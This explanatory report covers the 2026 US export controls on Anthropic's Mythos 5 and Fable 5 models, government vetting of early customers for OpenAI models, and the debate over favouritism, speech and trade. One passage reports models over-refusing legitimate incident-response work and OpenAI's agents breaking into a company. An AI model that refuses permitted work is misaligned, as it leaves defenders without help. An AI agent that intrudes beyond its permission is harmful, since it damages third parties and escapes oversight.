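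On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies or given public notice, both of which the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology to control.

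Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to formally approve is-informed letters. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

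His answer explains why a letter needs less approval than a licence, but not whether the department had met the 2018 act's separate requirements for emerging technologies. The reference to CAISI is also puzzling because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards. If so, on 12 June the department either hadn't yet heard CAISI's view or gave more weight to something else.

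### From a ban to a list

On 26 June, the deadline the House members had set, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again to say that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to the organisations named in the letter's Annex A, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

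The list removed the practical obstacle that had forced the shutdown, because Anthropic could easily check whether an account belonged to one of about a hundred institutions. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. Lutnick had begun by restricting foreigners, but now an American hospital or bank missing from Annex A could not use Mythos 5 either.

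Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. He wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had promised officials a better filter, earlier access for government testers to its most advanced models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to help those testers, and computing power for government research.

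Executive Order 14409 makes early government access to models voluntary. Anthropic offered more of this access while its two best models were under export controls, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the offer was. In an August letter, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked what legal authority officials use when they ask a developer to modify a model and mention export controls as the alternative, and how officials record such requests.

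In practice, the approved list remained in effect after the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence for anyone, yet it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to limit the preview to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If officials only received the names, OpenAI was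 still choosing its customers, but if they had to approve each one, they could also refuse.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It said it had agreed because this looked like the quickest way to a wide release. According to TechCentral, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The limit on customers ended with the public release on 9 July.

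No export order or licence was involved, and officials had not yet finished the framework for choosing trusted partners jointly with developers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI was responding to an implicit threat, since the government had just shut down its rival's models. The timing fits, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI would therefore probably have consulted officials even without a threat, but it might not have accepted a limit on its customers.

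In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still refuse a request from the White House, but it has to consider what the Commerce Department might do next.

### Who chose the first users after June

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models before their wider release (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If officials carried this through, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak might admit only partners the government had approved, according to a summary by Reporter.gr. A White House official denied that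 the government approves releases, saying that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. The denial doesn't directly address who approves early users, which was the subject of CNBC's report.

Companies evidently believed a list existed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", but nobody outside the administration seemed to know how it worked.

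Later releases differed a good deal. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, but that doesn't mean officials chose the customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. All the partners were American organisations. Anthropic again wrote that it was coordinating with the government to widen access, according to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

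OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra that month for its own reasons. Approved business users in Daybreak got the model first, and OpenAI planned a version with extra cyber safeguards for paying ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that the model had reached OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability and that the company had paused some internal work in August to add stricter safeguards. Altman said the release had taken longer than he hoped.

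| Release in 2026 | First users | Government's reported part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, return on 26 June | More than 100 US institutions | Lutnick approved the list | Semafor |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 partners | Asked for the limit and, by Altman's account, approved each customer | McNeal |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | General public | No limit on customers reported | Axios |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Vetted US organisations | Consulted on wider access | Enikos.gr |
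| GPT-6 Astra, September | Approved Daybreak businesses | OpenAI cited its own safeguards | Hindustan Times |

The government's say over who could use a model seems to have lasted longest for restricted models and for users abroad. By autumn, companies were selling their public models without a reported list of approved customers. The Commerce Department could change that with one letter, because it never renounced the powers it used in June.

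### The case for letting officials choose

Officials sometimes know things that a developer can't. Anthropic can check a telecommunications company's security procedures, but it can't read classified reports on whether a foreign intelligence service has people inside that company. If the concern about the South Korean partner was sound, the government had a good reason to object. That reason supports letting the government veto a named partner, with an explanation the developer can examine, but not requiring government approval for every bank and hospital on the list.

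The June letter was also faster than a public rule on AI models, taking effect within hours instead of months. If a flaw in a model let strangers build powerful exploits, a delay of weeks could be disastrous. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that the government had needed "just two weeks" to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI. But defenders who relied on Mythos 5 went without it for those two weeks, and the House members' questions show that nobody outside the department could tell whether the danger justified that.

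Sacks's complaint about Anthropic also has some merit. The company was judging how serious a fault in its own product was, and it would lose money by withdrawing the product. Someone other than the seller should be able to stop a release. Anthropic agreed even on the night of the shutdown, so the two sides disagreed mainly about procedure and evidence.

### Favouritism, speech and trade

On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were under export controls, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own restricted model. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The scores are close enough that the department should have explained why it restricted only one of the companies. They don't prove that the two models were equally dangerous,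 since CyberGym doesn't test building exploit chains, Anthropic's main worry.

At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, to express concern about the government's actions, according to Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. Some signatories work for companies that would lose business under such controls, so the number of signatories is weak evidence on its own. The detailed evidence was stronger. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had read an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic's tests, in which weaker public models found the same flaws, supported his view.

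Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight. The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of the president, imagines an official naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but argues that outsiders would not find out, because the administration publishes neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done much the same.

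The free speech argument applies mainly to public models. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a civil liberties group, warned that a few people could come to control "an extraordinarily powerful expressive technology" without democratic accountability. People use Fable 5 to write, study and argue, and the June order stopped all of these uses because of a concern about hacking. Limiting a specialised security tool to a short list of approved users raises much less of a free speech concern.

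The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own trade policy. In July 2025 the president had created a programme to sell complete packages of American AI to allies and partners, and the companies it selected would get faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The June shutdown gave those buyers a reason to hesitate. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, was uneasy by the end of the month. He wrote that the president had been right to favour innovation and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A State Department representative told Combs that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive".

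The senators' letter gives the example of a company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. The company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' refusals got in the way. This example concerns safeguards more than export controls, but it supports the senators' broader worry that developers afraid of a sudden order will make their models refuse too much.

Allies continued to depend on Washington for access after the controls ended. The administration was still keeping its partners from the strongest models in early July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Enikos.gr reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later asked for new models to be kept from the UK AI Security Institute until American testers had finished. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete,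 told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

Giving American agencies a few weeks to repair their systems first is defensible, but a power station in Britain runs much of the same software as one in Ohio. An attacker who breaks into an ally's network can use that access to reach American networks.

Anthropic, OpenAI, the five senators and the Center for American Progress all want a lasting public process to replace private letters and requests. The think tank would let the president restrict a model temporarily if he disclosed the restriction and courts could review it. Under those conditions, the government could have issued a quick order in June, but the department would have had to defend it.

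### An agency's place on the list

Lutnick's June letter gave the agencies in Annex A written permission, whereas in April departments had only an email promising more information. But the permission came from another department, which could withdraw it without consulting the agencies. Government bodies could also lose access, as parts of the NSA did with Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits.

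An agency's contractors might also need permission. The letter covered the listed organisations and their foreign employees, so a department could have been on the list while the company maintaining its payment system was not. The department's staff could then have used Mythos 5 to find a flaw in the system, but the company's engineers could not have used it to check their repair.

CISA was better placed because it was using the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover. An agency that can do its work with an older version has a good reason to keep that version available for searching copies of its code, even though newer versions behave more safely.

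In September, Anthropic's Teresa Carlson told a cybersecurity conference that the company had worked "very closely with the White House" to release its models quickly, FedScoop reported. So even after satisfying its lawyers, its security officials and Anthropic, an agency should ask the White House and the Commerce Department whether they might object before it moves any work to a restricted model. It should also find out which official would tell it if the answer changed.
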